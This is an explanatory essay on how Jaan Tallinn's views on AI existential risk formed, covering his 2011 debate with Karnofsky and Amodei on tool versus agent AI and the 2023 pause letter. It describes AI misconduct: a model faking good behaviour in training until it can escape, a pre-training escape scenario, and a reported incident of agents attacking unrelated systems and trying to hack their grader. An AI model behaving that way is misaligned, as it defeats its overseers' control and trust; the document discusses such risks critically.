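# Jaan Tallinn's views on AI risk and how they formed

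## How Tallinn came to worry about AI, 2009 to 2012

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor. He grew up in Soviet Estonia, studied theoretical physics at the University of Tartu and made video games. He then helped write Kazaa, a file-sharing program that by some estimates accounted for half of all internet traffic at its peak, and later Skype, the internet calling service that eBay bought in 2005. Since about 2009 he has spent much of his time and money acting on the view that advanced AI could end human control of the future. He has also invested in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic, although he would like to see their line of work halted. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) quotes him on the training of AI models: "that process needs to stop".

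Tallinn uses several terms repeatedly. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing humanity's future in some other way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all of those tasks. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which is then better at building the next one.

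Tallinn explained recursive self-improvement to the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold in May 2026. Building an AI takes a good deal of ordinary programming, he said, and AI now writes code, so each generation of models helps engineers build the scaffolding for the next. Chip designers use AI too, and the chips then run more AI. He compared the effect to an epidemic, in which more viruses mean more infections. If a capability C improves at a rate proportional to its own level, so that dC/dt = kC, then C grows as e^(kt) and doubles every (ln 2)/k years. How alarming that is depends on k. A loop that runs through chip factories may take years to double a capability. Tallinn thinks a much faster loop may eventually come, with software in a data centre improving itself without waiting for new hardware. People in the field use the term "hard takeoff" for a jump in capability that is too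 fast for anyone to react to or reverse.

### The reading and the meeting

Tallinn encountered the argument through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit. Tallinn has said that he read the case for recursive self-improvement on Overcoming Bias, a blog about reasoning where Yudkowsky posted essays. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an April 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that he came across Yudkowsky's writings near the end of his Skype career. He said that he met Yudkowsky "almost exactly 14 years ago", looked for flaws in his arguments, found none, and wondered how he could help.

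Other accounts support the date. In his 2019 essay *Dissident Messages*, written for a collection edited by John Brockman, Tallinn recalled a four-hour conversation in March 2009 at a chain restaurant beside a Californian freeway. Mara Hvistendahl's profile of him for Popular Science, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, which also ran in the Guardian in 2019, describes a four-hour meeting too, at a Panera Bread in Millbrae. She places it nine years before a dinner at which Tallinn was 46, which also gives 2009.

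The events before the meeting are less clear. In Hvistendahl's version, Tallinn found Yudkowsky in 2007 through the online essay "Staring into the Singularity", which predicted that human civilisation would end within thirty years. He then discovered that Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 articles and posts, wrote a program to collect them in date order and format them for his iPhone, and spent most of a year reading them. When he had finished, he emailed Yudkowsky, and they met soon afterwards. But if he began reading in 2007, he would have finished in 2008, so some months are unaccounted for. Perhaps he found the essay well before he began on the rest. Hvistendahl's version doesn't contradict Tallinn's own, which starts with the blog.

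When the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, gave Tallinn an award in 2012, it listed him as an adviser and one of its ten largest donors since 2007. So he was already paying attention to existential risk in general two years before he met with Yudkowsky. He may still have first heard about the risk from AI through Yudkowsky's circle. In a conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), in which he defended the Singularity Institute, Tallinn said it was the first group to bring "Friendly AI" to his attention, meaning the problem of making machines that will not destroy people in pursuit of their goals.

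A smaller disagreement concerns when Tallinn made his money. Hvistendahl writes that he cashed in his shares after eBay bought Skype in 2005 and looked for something to do, while Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) dates the sale that made his fortune to 2009. The phrase "the end of my Skype career" is imprecise in any case, since the Lifeboat Foundation's 2012 biography still described him as one of Skype's lead architects.

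Most of this story rests on Tallinn's own recollection, often a decade or more after the event. Yudkowsky confirms the meeting, and told Popular Science that Tallinn "genuinely understood the underlying concepts and the details", which he thought very rare. Neither man says which objections Tallinn tried, but Tallinn has described his general method, which is to look for bugs in an argument as a programmer would. He asks whether each step is specified well enough that a machine could follow it, or whether a metaphor is hiding a gap. If he finds no bug, he gives the argument some probability but does not treat it as proven. He has also urged people to reason from first principles and distrust analogy, in an interview reposted by CSER, the Cambridge centre he later helped to found. But his public case relies a good deal on analogies, and Hvistendahl noticed that he falls back on them whenever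 he is not talking to other programmers.

### The argument from human dominance

*Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a December 2010 fundraising notice from the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), includes a short early statement by Tallinn. He wrote that people became the dominant species by being the most intelligent one, and that "This century we are going to cede that crown to machines." He added that machines would then steer history, and that people would have one shot at getting the transition right.

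In later versions of the argument, Tallinn often begins by saying that humans, rather than chimpanzees, determine the planet's future because humans are more capable. *Dissident Messages* applies the same idea to history. Tallinn wrote that for the last hundred thousand years the world has been in a "human-brain regime", in which human brains have been the most sophisticated mechanism shaping the future. For most of that time, humans achieved little beyond survival and tribal politics, but later they replaced forests with cities. If control depends on capability, it will pass from humans to whatever becomes more capable than they are.

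AI will probably not stop at the human level, because there is no sign that this level is a ceiling. Evolution is a blind and clumsy process, yet it produced people relatively soon after animals appeared. It also worked under constraints such as the width of the birth canal, which has no equivalent for an AI developer. Tallinn uses the same facts to suggest that human-level AI may not be far off. That inference is more doubtful, because a short time for evolution can still be a long time for a research programme.

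The remaining step, about speed, comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design better machines, which could do the same. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Tallinn got this argument from Yudkowsky and has called it the main realisation that persuaded him. He learned only later how old the worry was. Turing had said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control.

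The argument that AI is dangerous because it could plan better than people does not depend on a fast takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself. By 2018 Tallinn accepted that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, might produce systems at or above human level that understand themselves too poorly to set off a fast takeoff in a laboratory. People would still no longer be the best planners on the planet. The speed of the change determines whether anyone has time to notice and correct a mistake.

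In *Dissident Messages*, Tallinn gives a physical reason why a more capable machine might harm people. People die within minutes outside a narrow range of temperature, pressure and oxygen. Computers don't need that range, and the Earth as it is now is almost certainly not the best place for efficient computation. A superintelligence that needed a great deal of computing might therefore cool the planet, for example, without any ill will towards its inhabitants.

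The psychologist Steven Pinker, who contributed to the same collection, thinks that forecasts of this kind attribute an alpha male's psychology to intelligence. He argues that human despots are a product of natural selection in one primate species, and that no law makes intelligent agents megalomaniacs. This is a weaker objection to Tallinn's scenario, where the harm is a side effect, than to scenarios in which machines seek power. But Tallinn's scenario assumes that the machine's goals will be ambitious and will leave out things people depend on.

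A harder problem for the chimpanzee comparison is that chimpanzees did not design people, whereas people will design AI and can try to choose its goals. Tallinn offers something like a reply in his essay. He points out that evolution did make people, who plan better than it does, build radios and spaceships, and now decide their own future. In that sense, evolution fell victim to its own control problem. Tallinn grants that engineers have some foresight and evolution had none. He writes that people are smarter than evolution, but leaves open whether they are smart enough. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about that question, which the analogy cannot settle.

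The argument does not depend on whether the machine is conscious. Tallinn complained to The Cognitive Revolution about a story, which he said was especially common in Asia, in which AI gets smarter until it becomes conscious, and is then just like other people and should have the vote. He thinks AI will probably not be conscious but "will just be very competent", and that competence is enough to take control of the future away from people. He gave Hvistendahl the example of a thermostat. Nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious, but one set to minus 30 degrees is a real problem for a person in the room.

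Some of the critics she cites dispute his priorities more than his reasoning. A few people who work on AI safety thought it was too early to plan restraints for machines that nobody yet understood. Terah Lyons, who then ran the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and research organizations, worried about nearer harms such as biased algorithms, though she added that some of these were precursors of what superintelligence might bring. Tallinn told another guest over dinner that he was "not interested in near-term risks."

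### The first gifts

After the 2009 meeting Tallinn wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000, according to Popular Science. At the end of 2010 he and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile-software startup, promised to match every donation made up to 20 January 2011, to a limit of $125,000. MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) announced that donors had reached the limit, which gave the institute $250,000 towards its work that year. MIRI did not say how the two men divided their half, so Tallinn's share is unknown.

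Hvistendahl put Tallinn's giving since the first cheque at more than $600,000 by 2018. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list last updated in April 2026, credits him with $1,631,447. That total includes matching funds that his gifts brought in, so he may have given much less himself. The list does not break the total down by year, so the cheque and the match are the only dated gifts from the early period. Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that he had sent the institute some money, and that what he did next was more important.

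### Carrying the argument to other people

Tallinn, who was well known for Skype, presented Yudkowsky's arguments to people who wanted a familiar name behind them. This fits how he describes his ethics. *Jaan Tallinn on existential risks* (Krakovna, 2015) quotes him calling himself "a convinced consequentialist", someone who judges actions by their results, and saying that one should look for areas where one's own effort makes the most difference. Very few people with a reputation in business were talking about AI risk in 2009, so he could make a difference by joining them.

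At first, Tallinn failed to persuade his Skype colleagues and close collaborators to worry about AI; he later wrote that the message was too crazy for its time. He also approached wealthy people. In a 2020 interview, Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, he recalled that in one of his earliest meetings on the subject, the investor Peter Thiel told him there was no point in talking to wealthy people about it. Tallinn estimates that he went on to talk to about a thousand billionaires and had "very little to show for it". Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, did take up the cause, but independently of him. Tallinn spoke at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, from 2010 onwards, and gave a talk there called *Why Now?* (2012). He also learned to vary his pitch, asking people whether they could program and whether they had children, then choosing among four explanations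 of the problem based on their answers.

The approach worked on Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge who had heard the arguments many times before. By Tallinn's account, Price wrote in the New York Times that he began to take them seriously because somebody with a practical reputation in software did. This is the clearest success Tallinn can point to, though it is slightly uncomfortable that Price was persuaded by who made the arguments. It is reasonable to give weight to a competent person's judgment, but building Skype shows that Tallinn is good at software and is only weak evidence that he can forecast what AI will do in fifty years.

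In 2012 Price, Tallinn and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, launched the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, which became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Tallinn contributed close to $200,000 to start it. The founders' statement, which the Lifeboat Foundation published with its award, is much milder than anything Tallinn says on his own. In it, the founders list AI alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, concede that the seriousness of these risks is hard to assess, and ask for more scientific work on them. They also propose to steer "a small fraction" of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and of its reputation, towards the task.

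Tallinn had seen respectable people soften a blunt message before. In *Dissident Messages* he recalls that Estonian dissidents said outright that the Soviet occupation must end. The artists, officials and politicians who took up the point after them had more to lose and at first talked about delegating some local powers, though the blunt version eventually won. He seems to have seen the Cambridge centre similarly, since he told Hvistendahl that its other subjects were "really just gateway drugs": people would come for climate change and stay for AI.

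Tallinn claims less credit for persuading Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist with whom he later founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit that issued the 2023 pause letter. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Tegmark was already "very primed to these arguments".

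## The 2011 debate with Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei

Tallinn gave his most detailed early defence of these ideas to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, and in February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed its staff. They named Tallinn and Peter Thiel as their two biggest endorsers, and said that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal without finding one. In the notes published by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky says he hadn't known about Tallinn and raises the idea of talking to him.

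Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then exchanged emails until 24 June. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the call. He had started his career as a biologist and did not move into AI until 2014. The emails are rougher and more useful than the transcript of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The transcript is a paraphrase that both men edited, so it shows what they were prepared to stand by more than what they said on the day.

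### Whether to act early

The practical question was whether the institute's work deserved money. Tallinn said that he knew little about its output, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He could vouch for the intelligence of its staff, and he wanted them to build tools such as "tripwires", automated mechanisms that a powerful AI would not notice and that would shut it down if it began to behave unexpectedly.

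Karnofsky thought this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied that he put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared his position to that of someone with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure without waiting for the ideal moment. For the same reason, he didn't mind that the institute had no commercial products, which Karnofsky wanted as a test of its insight.

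Tallinn also put the chance of AGI arriving within two decades, by 2031, at 10% or more. Karnofsky said the estimate didn't sound unreasonable. They disagreed mainly about what the arrival would be like. Tallinn gave a double-digit probability to a hard takeoff this century, and he held that every form of it is dangerous because nobody could undo it. It could come, for example, from an AI rewriting its own code, or from a group of scientists whose minds had been copied into computers and who then built their own AGI in a very short time.

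During the call Tallinn said it was as though they were trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei thought the comparison assumed too much knowledge. There might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what people expected, and the steps they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He also thought the institute's terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may be no help to the bomb squad and should spend their time on something else.

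Tallinn answered with his argument from human dominance, and said that the burden of proof therefore fell on anyone who thought the institute's work could not be useful. His argument is a reason to think the danger is real, but Amodei also doubted that anyone knew how to prevent it, and the argument does not address that doubt. Early work on a real danger can still be useless or make things worse.

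### The "Google Maps AGI"

Karnofsky's main argument was about what AGI would look like, and he asked why people could not build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions or makes predictions. Tallinn worried that an oracle might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to work out its answer. Karnofsky had something simpler in mind. He said computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight, without rewriting their own code, because people understood arithmetic and could write the procedure down for a faster machine. If people came to understand prediction equally well, he argued, they could do the same again. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario that he "hadn't even considered".

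By 18 May Karnofsky had written the idea out as a few lines of code. The user states a goal, and the program turns it into a scoring rule U. For each action a in a list A, a prediction function P uses a fixed body of data D to work out what would happen. The program scores each predicted outcome and keeps the action with the highest score:

a* = the a in A that maximises U(P(a, D))

The last line of the program only reports a* and its likely consequences. Suppose a doctor asks for a way to cure a disease. The program predicts the result of every available research plan, scores each by the number of patients cured, and displays the best. If that plan involves a trial the doctor finds unacceptable, the doctor adds a constraint and runs the program again. Karnofsky compared this to Google Maps, which finds a better route than its user could but does not drive the car. He said that only the prediction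 function would need to exceed what people and computers could already do.

The program could not run as written, because the list of possible actions is far too long. A 20-step plan with 100 options at each step has 100^20, or 10^40, versions. A real system would have to search selectively, and the search is one more part that can go wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011) made a related point, and also argued that a machine that predicts the effects of each possible answer and picks the best is already an agent. The second argument doesn't quite apply to Karnofsky's program, which scores the user's actions and not the effects of its own reports, but a designer would have to keep the two separate.

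### Tallinn's replies

Tallinn thought the design was unstable, because somebody could turn the oracle into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program, for example one that repeatedly asks the oracle which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add. But he wasn't certain that an AI sending packets could achieve as much as a well-funded person with a body, and he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect it. He worried more about a human using the oracle to take over the world, and thought research on making AI friendly would not help there, since a greedy user would ignore it. Tallinn granted that the research would be of little use by then, but said it could make it more likely that somebody built a safe AI first.

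Tallinn also expected the developers to ask the program how to improve its own code, much as programmers use a compiler to compile its next version. Karnofsky was not sure that it could do this, because evolution had refined human prediction through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and the machine would not have that opportunity. He thought that even if it could improve itself, its owner would first ask it for medical advances or superweapons. Tallinn replied that human reasoning is not the upper limit, since evolution selected for the survival of genes and not for good thinking. He added that software teams are always short of programmers. Karnofsky replied that a team would use an early AGI only in ways that were "clearly safe", such as asking it for suggestions and then considering them.

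Tallinn thought competition would make this restraint harder. Groups with rival systems would be under enormous pressure to improve their predictions, to cut the time a system spends waiting for a human, and to sabotage each other. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure, especially about sabotage, but didn't think it mattered much. He thought the first group to switch on such a system could use it to stop all the others, so a world with several reckless owners was very unlikely.

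The last dispute was about the prediction function. Tallinn called it "a rug" under which Karnofsky had swept all the potential problems. Tallinn asked what would stop an oracle from doing damage while working on a really hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt, if it preferred a future in which it had found the answer and knew the laws of physics better than people do. Karnofsky answered that predicting means estimating an action's consequences without performing it. He said that people do this safely all the time and that a computer evaluating a formula has no need to interfere with the world.

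Karnofsky has the stronger argument about his own program, because Tallinn's test question assumes that the oracle prefers some futures to others, which Karnofsky denied. But Karnofsky could rule out such preferences only by assuming that people would know how the prediction function worked.

### How it ended

On 24 June Tallinn tried to summarize Karnofsky's position in one sentence. He wrote that, disasters aside, Karnofsky must believe there was at least a 99% chance that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance below 10% because too many conditions had to hold at once, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence.

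If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three claims, each assuming the earlier ones are true, then the probability that all three are true is p₁p₂p₃. If the three probabilities are equal, each must be about 99.7% for the product to reach 99%, so Tallinn was right that this is a lot to ask. But three claims at 90% each still give 73%. For the product to fall below 10%, each must be under about 46%, and for it to fall below 1%, under about 22%. Joining three claims with AND is not enough to make the probability that low, so Tallinn must also have thought that at least one of the claims was more likely false than true.

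Karnofsky said that the summary wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought it most likely that narrow AI, meaning AI built for particular tasks, would make the institute's work obsolete before AGI arrived, perhaps by doing the same research much faster. He also saw a strong chance that the whole framework was wrong and would look silly in fifty years. He gave the Google Maps AGI most of the remaining probability, which was relatively small. His case against funding the institute therefore didn't depend on the 99% figure. He also observed that one can rephrase any prediction as a long string of conditions, and that each of them saw the other's scenario that way.

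Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn differed less over computer science than over philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and intuitions about how people would use AI. Tallinn saw little value in analysing the disagreement further. He said they had found a concrete difference about one probability, which was enough to explain why they valued the institute differently.

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the charity and restated the argument as a distinction between "tools", which display their conclusions, and "agents", which act on them. Amodei reviewed a draft. Karnofsky thought that if the institute released an all-powerful agent with a "Friendly" goal, the chance of catastrophe would exceed 90%, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the reasoning first. In June 2012 Yudkowsky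 answered the part about tools in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

### What people then built

For some years the evidence seemed to favour Karnofsky. In pre-training, the long and costly first stage of training, a language model learns from a mass of text to predict what comes next. The model does nothing in the world unless other software passes its output on. In an April 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant judged that both camps had been fairly wrong, because the models were more general than Karnofsky's side had expected but "extremely non-agentic".

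That verdict is out of date, because developers have since turned these predictors into agents by running them in a loop. A program carries out the action the model chooses, such as running a command, and feeds back the result so the model can choose the next one. This is close to Tallinn's master program, although the loop didn't work well until models became more capable and received further training. Karnofsky had thought nobody reasonable would be tempted to connect a predictor this way until they were very confident it was safe. The pseudonymous writer Gwern better predicted the incentives in a forecast also quoted in the 2023 discussion: AIs that act for themselves will be more capable and worth more money than AIs that only advise.

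Developers have also put AI to work on building AI, as Tallinn expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how its engineers went from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that edit whole files, and then agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026. In February 2025 the share was in the low single digits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This use of AI goes well beyond asking for suggestions and considering them. But nothing so far has been a hard takeoff in Tallinn's sense. The change took years and people are still involved, which fits Karnofsky's expectation that teams of humans and computers would come first. Anthropic says that AI cannot yet design and develop its successor without people.

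The evidence on side effects is mixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Tallinn had feared damage of this general kind, done in the course of getting an answer. But the incident does not show that prediction alone is dangerous, the claim Karnofsky disputed, because these agents had the means to act.

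Karnofsky's weakest assumption, in hindsight, was that people would understand the predictor. He had doubted that a machine could learn general intelligence by trial and error, because he thought it would need a perfect simulation of the world to practise in. He expected people to work out how human prediction works and then program it. Instead, developers trained models on human writing and got a general predictor whose workings they only partly understand. Tallinn did not foresee this method either, but his complaint about the rug applies to it fairly well.

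In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. With five years left, Tallinn's estimate of "at least 10%" by 2031 looks cautious. Events so far can neither confirm nor refute his double-digit probability of death from AI.

### What Karnofsky and Amodei came to think

Karnofsky changed his mind first, mostly for reasons other than Tallinn's arguments. In 2011 and 2012 he took the lack of support from AI experts as a sign that they had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more of them, he found that they were largely uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have reasons for dismissing it. He was then surprised by how well people received *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the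 same case as the institute. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that agents might be much easier to build than tools, and that modern methods made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He did not give up on tools altogether, but he had become more doubtful that the approach was feasible.

Karnofsky now works at Anthropic on the policy that sets out its safeguards for more capable models. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but that the odds of things going well are roughly even, even if humanity stays reckless. That makes him at least as worried as Tallinn was in 2011, although things could fail to go well without everyone dying.

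Amodei still had doubts about the institute after the call. In a conversation with MIRI (2013), Karnofsky said he and Amodei often talked about what they saw as its bad strategy. By 2016 Amodei was working on AI risk himself, and he now accepts much of what Tallinn was arguing. He says AI has begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

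He still makes the objection he made to the bomb, however. In the January essay he complained that predictions of inevitable disaster rest on a vague conceptual argument with many hidden assumptions. He also thinks slowing down makes sense now that researchers can study the danger in real models, though it made little sense when models were too weak to reveal much about it. In November he still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

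## The 2023 call to pause large training runs

In the 2011 debate, Tallinn and Karnofsky argued mostly about what people would do with a finished AI. By 2023 Tallinn was more worried about the process of making one. He explained why on The Cognitive Revolution that April, a few weeks after FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs.

### "Summon and tame"

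Tallinn describes the history of AI as a loss of understanding. In the 1980s, engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down the rules they used, which anyone could then read. In supervised learning, which came next, people labelled examples, such as pictures of digits, and the program learned to tell them apart. The pre-training of language models is unsupervised, so nobody labels anything, and the program learns whatever skills help it predict the text. Tallinn calls this "summon and tame". A company spends hundreds of millions of dollars to "summon an uncontrollable mind", examines the result, and then tries to tame it. He thinks this works only while the mind is not very powerful.

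In a 2019 interview with Palladium, *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, Tallinn had already said that people might "pull an evolution", by which he meant throwing computing power at a simple algorithm and getting AGI without understanding how. He thought this unlikely at the time, though he didn't know how unlikely. By April 2023 he thought it more likely than not that the current methods would lead to AGI.

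The taming also has a problem that Tallinn says he had no idea about a decade earlier. Developers select a model for how it behaves, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model may give honest answers because it has come to value honesty, or because it has worked out that honest answers get it through training. Tallinn is most scared of an AI that realises it is in training and plays along until it can escape.

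He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced but gave them no understanding of that goal. They evolved habits and desires that led to children in the ancestral environment but often don't now, for example when people use contraception. An AI might likewise behave well in training and pursue something else once its circumstances change.

Evolution is a closer comparison than chimpanzees, because evolution and AI training both select by results. But developers can also choose the training data, test a model during training and try to understand its internal workings. Tallinn wants much more research into those workings. The comparison with evolution is a good reason not to treat a model's good behaviour as proof of good motives, but it doesn't show that the motives will be bad.

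### Why he thinks AI differs from other technologies

Tallinn describes AI as automated decision-making by something non-human that keeps getting more competent. Anyone who delegates a decision gives up some control over the result. People decide how other technologies are developed, but they can delegate decisions about AI development to AI itself, and Tallinn thinks these are the most dangerous decisions to delegate.

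In a 2024 interview on Manifold, Tallinn also distinguished between two frontiers in AI. One is working out where to use finished models, which he regards as ordinary technology that governments have experience regulating. The other is pre-training, which goes on for months while nobody knows quite what is happening inside the model.

Tallinn offered a rough account of how a disaster might start there. The training data describes data centres and their security flaws, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was good enough at computer security to help him set up his own firewall. The data also includes text that could prompt a model to imitate somebody who wants to hack systems and copy himself. The model would not need goals of its own, but an agent it simulated might start treating the chips as its environment and escape with a few graphics cards' worth of the model. Hsu asked where such an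 agent would get a lasting motive. Tallinn answered that he was "totally speculating", and that his real point was that nobody could guarantee it wouldn't happen.

This is the weakest part of his case. During pre-training, software compares the model's predictions with the real text, adjusts the model and discards the predictions, so a simulated hacker has no obvious route to the network. The distinction between the frontiers matters even without an escape, because developers find out what a model can do only after they have made it, and by then somebody can misuse or steal it.

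Tallinn prefers reasoning from first principles to reasoning by analogy, a distinction he credits to Elon Musk in the interview that CSER reposted. This approach is meant for unprecedented cases like this one. Engineers reached the moon by doing calculations, not by asking how they would behave if they were a rocket. But Tallinn lacks the well-tested equations they had. His own proposals borrow from the control of nuclear material and from synthetic biology, so he evidently thinks some experience with other technologies carries over. That experience comes from regulating dangerous materials and experiments, and it may suit pre-training better than the rules for consumer products do.

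### The estimate of 1% to 50%

Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that each tenfold increase in the amount of computation used in a training run carried a 1% to 50% chance of a life-ending disaster. Such increases were then coming every 6 to 18 months. To get a single figure, he took the geometric mean, √(0.01 × 0.50), which is about 7%. He thought developers could probably make five or six more such increases, and that by then "we are more likely dead than not".

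That conclusion doesn't follow if the risk stays at 7% per increase. If each increase carries an independent risk p, the chance of disaster over n increases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 7%, the chance is about 35% after six increases and passes 50% only after ten.

Tallinn's conclusion does follow from his range if one averages it differently. One can treat the risk as equally likely to fall anywhere between 1% and 50% on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1% to 2% counts as much as the step from 25% to 50%. The average risk is then (0.50 − 0.01)/ln 50, or about 12.5%, because the high values raise it. If the risk of each increase is drawn separately from that distribution, the total risk passes 50% at the sixth increase. Tallinn didn't say he had calculated it this way.

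The total risk also depends on whether the individual risks are independent. There may be one true risk, the same every time, which Tallinn doesn't know. In that case each survival is a sign that the risk is low, and the total grows more slowly.

| Assumption | Chance of disaster after five increases | After six | Increases needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% every time | 30% | 35% | 10 |
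| Independent risks averaging 12.5% | 49% | 55% | 6 |
| One unknown risk from the same spread, repeated | 40% | 43% | 9 |

All three rows depend on the range, which is Tallinn's judgement. He gave no data or model to support it. Asked whether he would have applied it to GPT-4, he admitted that hindsight made him want to say no, but he thought that, given what he knew beforehand, an estimate below 1% would have been unreasonable. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence about the risk, since a run with a 7% risk ends well 93% of the time.

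Cost also limits how far training runs can grow. Six tenfold increases multiply compute by a million, so a run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $100 trillion at the same prices, roughly what the world produces in a year. Five or six more increases are possible only if computing gets far cheaper, so the pace of 2023 could not have continued for long on spending alone.

Tallinn found far more of a safety culture at Anthropic than at DeepMind or OpenAI, but called such differences second-order compared with the risk that all three were taking. Anthropic argued that it needed the most capable models to do useful safety research on them. Tallinn thought this made a lot of sense, but saw a genuine dilemma because each new model might kill everyone.

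### How the letter came about

FLI's leaders held a call on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Newspaper columnists had begun to write about the danger, and people inside the AI companies were worried in private. Tallinn says that FLI wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that worried people know that others are worried and know that the others know it too. He had also noticed that company leaders talked about slowing down at some point but never said when, and he said the idea behind the letter was "how about now?"

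Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the open letter quickly, consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) is dated 22 March, the day after the call. By 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported on it for Fortune, it had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565. Tallinn said the speed of the response astonished FLI and caused technical problems.

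Tallinn and the other signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but said other AI research could continue. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies could not agree on a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose one. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check, so that any system that followed the rules would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

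The letter covers a broader range of risks than Tallinn's own argument. It lists propaganda and job losses before minds that might replace people, much as the founders of the Cambridge centre had grouped AI with climate change.

Some drafts of the call specified six months and others did not. Tallinn explained in April 2023 that a six-month pause would show that pausing was possible, and that even a refusal would be informative. If companies refused an indefinite pause, he argued, people could still claim that they would have agreed to six months, but nobody could claim this if FLI had asked for six months and been refused.

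In 2026 Tallinn gave Manifold a different reason, saying that FLI had set a limit partly to make it obvious that no pause is feasible without government intervention. The two reasons are compatible, since in both the short pause is a test that companies might fail. But the later one suggests that failure was expected, whereas in April 2023 he gave double-digit probabilities both to a pause and to no pause. Hindsight has probably changed his account a little, though the original letter already called for governments to step in.

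### The objections

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first reference is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" and said that the letter promoted priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

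DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* also differs from Tallinn on where the danger lies. It attributes the harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, so it calls on regulators to enforce transparency and accountability and to prevent exploitative labour practices. Tallinn regards deployment as the area that governments already know how to handle.

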